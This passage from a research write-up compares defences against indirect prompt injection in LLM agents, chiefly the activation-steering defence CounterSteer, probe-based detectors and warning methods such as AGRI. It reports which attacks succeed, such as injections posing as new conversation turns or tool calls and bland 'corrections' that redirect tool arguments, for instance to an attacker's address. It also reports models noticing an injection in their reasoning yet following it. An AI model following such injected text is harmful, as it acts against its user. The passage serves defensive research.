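Russinovich also gave a white-box attacker the exact steering vector and strength used to defend gpt-oss-20b. The attacker succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (3.8%, 95% confidence interval 1.1–13.0%). But the attacker's optimised texts worked less often than plain injections against the undefended model (22 times compared with 26), so a better search might succeed more often. A similar test on Qwen3-30B was inconclusive.

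The defence also depends on keeping the edit strong enough. Weakening the edit by a fifth would raise one attack's success rate from 9.6% to 59.6%, but texts written to weaken it did so by less than 1%.

Another test replayed 2,018 texts that had succeeded in a public contest on email attacks. None worked on the defended gpt-oss-20b, but only 6.2% of attempts worked on the undefended model. The contestants had written the texts for other models, and the contest's prompts included warnings against injections. In a sample, removing those warnings raised the attack success rate on the undefended model from 7.0% to 25.4%.

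Some attacks also transferred between models in the replay. Of the 1,537 attempts repeated on Qwen3-30B, 62 succeeded on both undefended models, compared with about 8 expected by chance. At least 90% of the successful attacks on each model imitated a new conversation turn or a tool call, while encoded or disguised texts almost never worked.

### Why altered details get through

An injection can hijack a tool, making the agent do something the user never requested. It can also manipulate an argument, a value that the agent passes to a tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a report, the injection can make the agent send it to the attacker's address.

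Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each kind of attack on 18 examples in gpt-oss-20b. With steering as the defence, tool hijacking succeeded at least once in 3 examples and argument manipulation in 13. Without it, argument manipulation succeeded in all 18. Steering lowered the success rate per attempt from 70.8% to 30.3%, but this offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

Some of the most successful attack wordings were bland corrections that claimed no special authority. Steering reduced the success rate of attacks that claimed authority by 65–79%, but that of plain ones by only 34%. This may be because a plain correction resembles ordinary information, which leaves little for a vector that targets treating text as an instruction to remove.

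Probes also suggest that the decision forms later. Their score for predicting whether the attack would succeed was 0.527 on the injected text, close to chance, and 0.824–0.903 when the model wrote the altered value. The probes may have missed an earlier signal that is not a simple direction. In successful attacks, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, about 1,300 characters into its response. CounterSteer does not edit that reasoning, but steering each token as the model wrote it hardly helped. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases, compared with 5 before.

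Yu and colleagues had better results on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering reduced the use of malicious arguments from 88.2% to 12.4%. Their example attack was an explicit command to email the attacker, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence.

SecAlign, a defence that finetunes the model, allowed argument manipulation in only 1 of the 18 examples, but its training had included the same kinds of wording. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with software that checks where each argument came from, but did not test the combination.

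### Rival defences that use activations

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use activations to decide when to warn the model. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool output contained an injection. In eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored 0.934 to 0.979 on unfamiliar tasks and attacks. A probe in Qwen3-8B also worked on transcripts from other models, so a small open model might be able to monitor a closed one.

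Detection alone did not make the models safe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites a breakdown of 634 steps in which the Qwen3-8B probe had detected an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not act defensively. Dong and colleagues therefore insert a short warning into the model's reasoning whenever the probe detects an injection, a method they call AGRI. It lowered attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% in Qwen3.5-27B.

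Their adaptive tests covered the probes but not the full defence. Russinovich built a version of AGRI and compared it with CounterSteer and two text filters, PIGuard and PromptGuard-2. The CounterSteer figures for gpt-oss-20b come from a separate run and differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Defence | AgentDojo attacks | Useful work kept | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% |
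| gpt-oss-20b | AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | CounterSteer | 7.2% | 94.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | AGRI | 10.0% | 100% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | PIGuard | 0.6% | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | PromptGuard-2 | 22.8% | 100% | 67.0% |

AGRI's protection against adaptive attacks differed greatly between the two models, perhaps because it relies on the model to act on the warning. CounterSteer was more consistent, but its developer ran the comparison. Dong and colleagues report that AGRI reduced attack success in gpt-oss-20b by a similar amount, from 44.0% to 7.0%, but lost only about 5% of useful work, compared with 22% for Russinovich's version. The two studies used different tasks and probes, so it is unclear which loss is more typical.

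A detector can also be good at finding injections but bad at finding the ones that succeed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five methods on a Qwen and a Gemma model. In Qwen, PIShield, which reads the activation at the end of the prompt, scored 0.898 on unsuccessful attacks but 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's task, scored 0.691 on unsuccessful attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. Each method was better at the same kind of attack in Gemma, but the best method overall was Dong and colleagues' probe in Qwen and PIShield in Gemma. *BASIS* (2026) therefore predicts separately whether an injection is present and whether it will succeed, so that a model does not have to refuse every document with a harmless injection. It reports strong protection across six models, including against adaptive attacks.

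Other defences adjust the steering strength or retrain the model. *ARGUS* (2025), designed for multimodal models, calculates a separate steering strength for each activation. Russinovich tried to adapt this rule for text-only agents but obtained no valid result. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to keep their activations stable when irrelevant text appears in the prompt. This reduced successful injections in five models. It also withstood an attacker trained against the defended model better than a related training method did. The tests covered only single responses, not agents.
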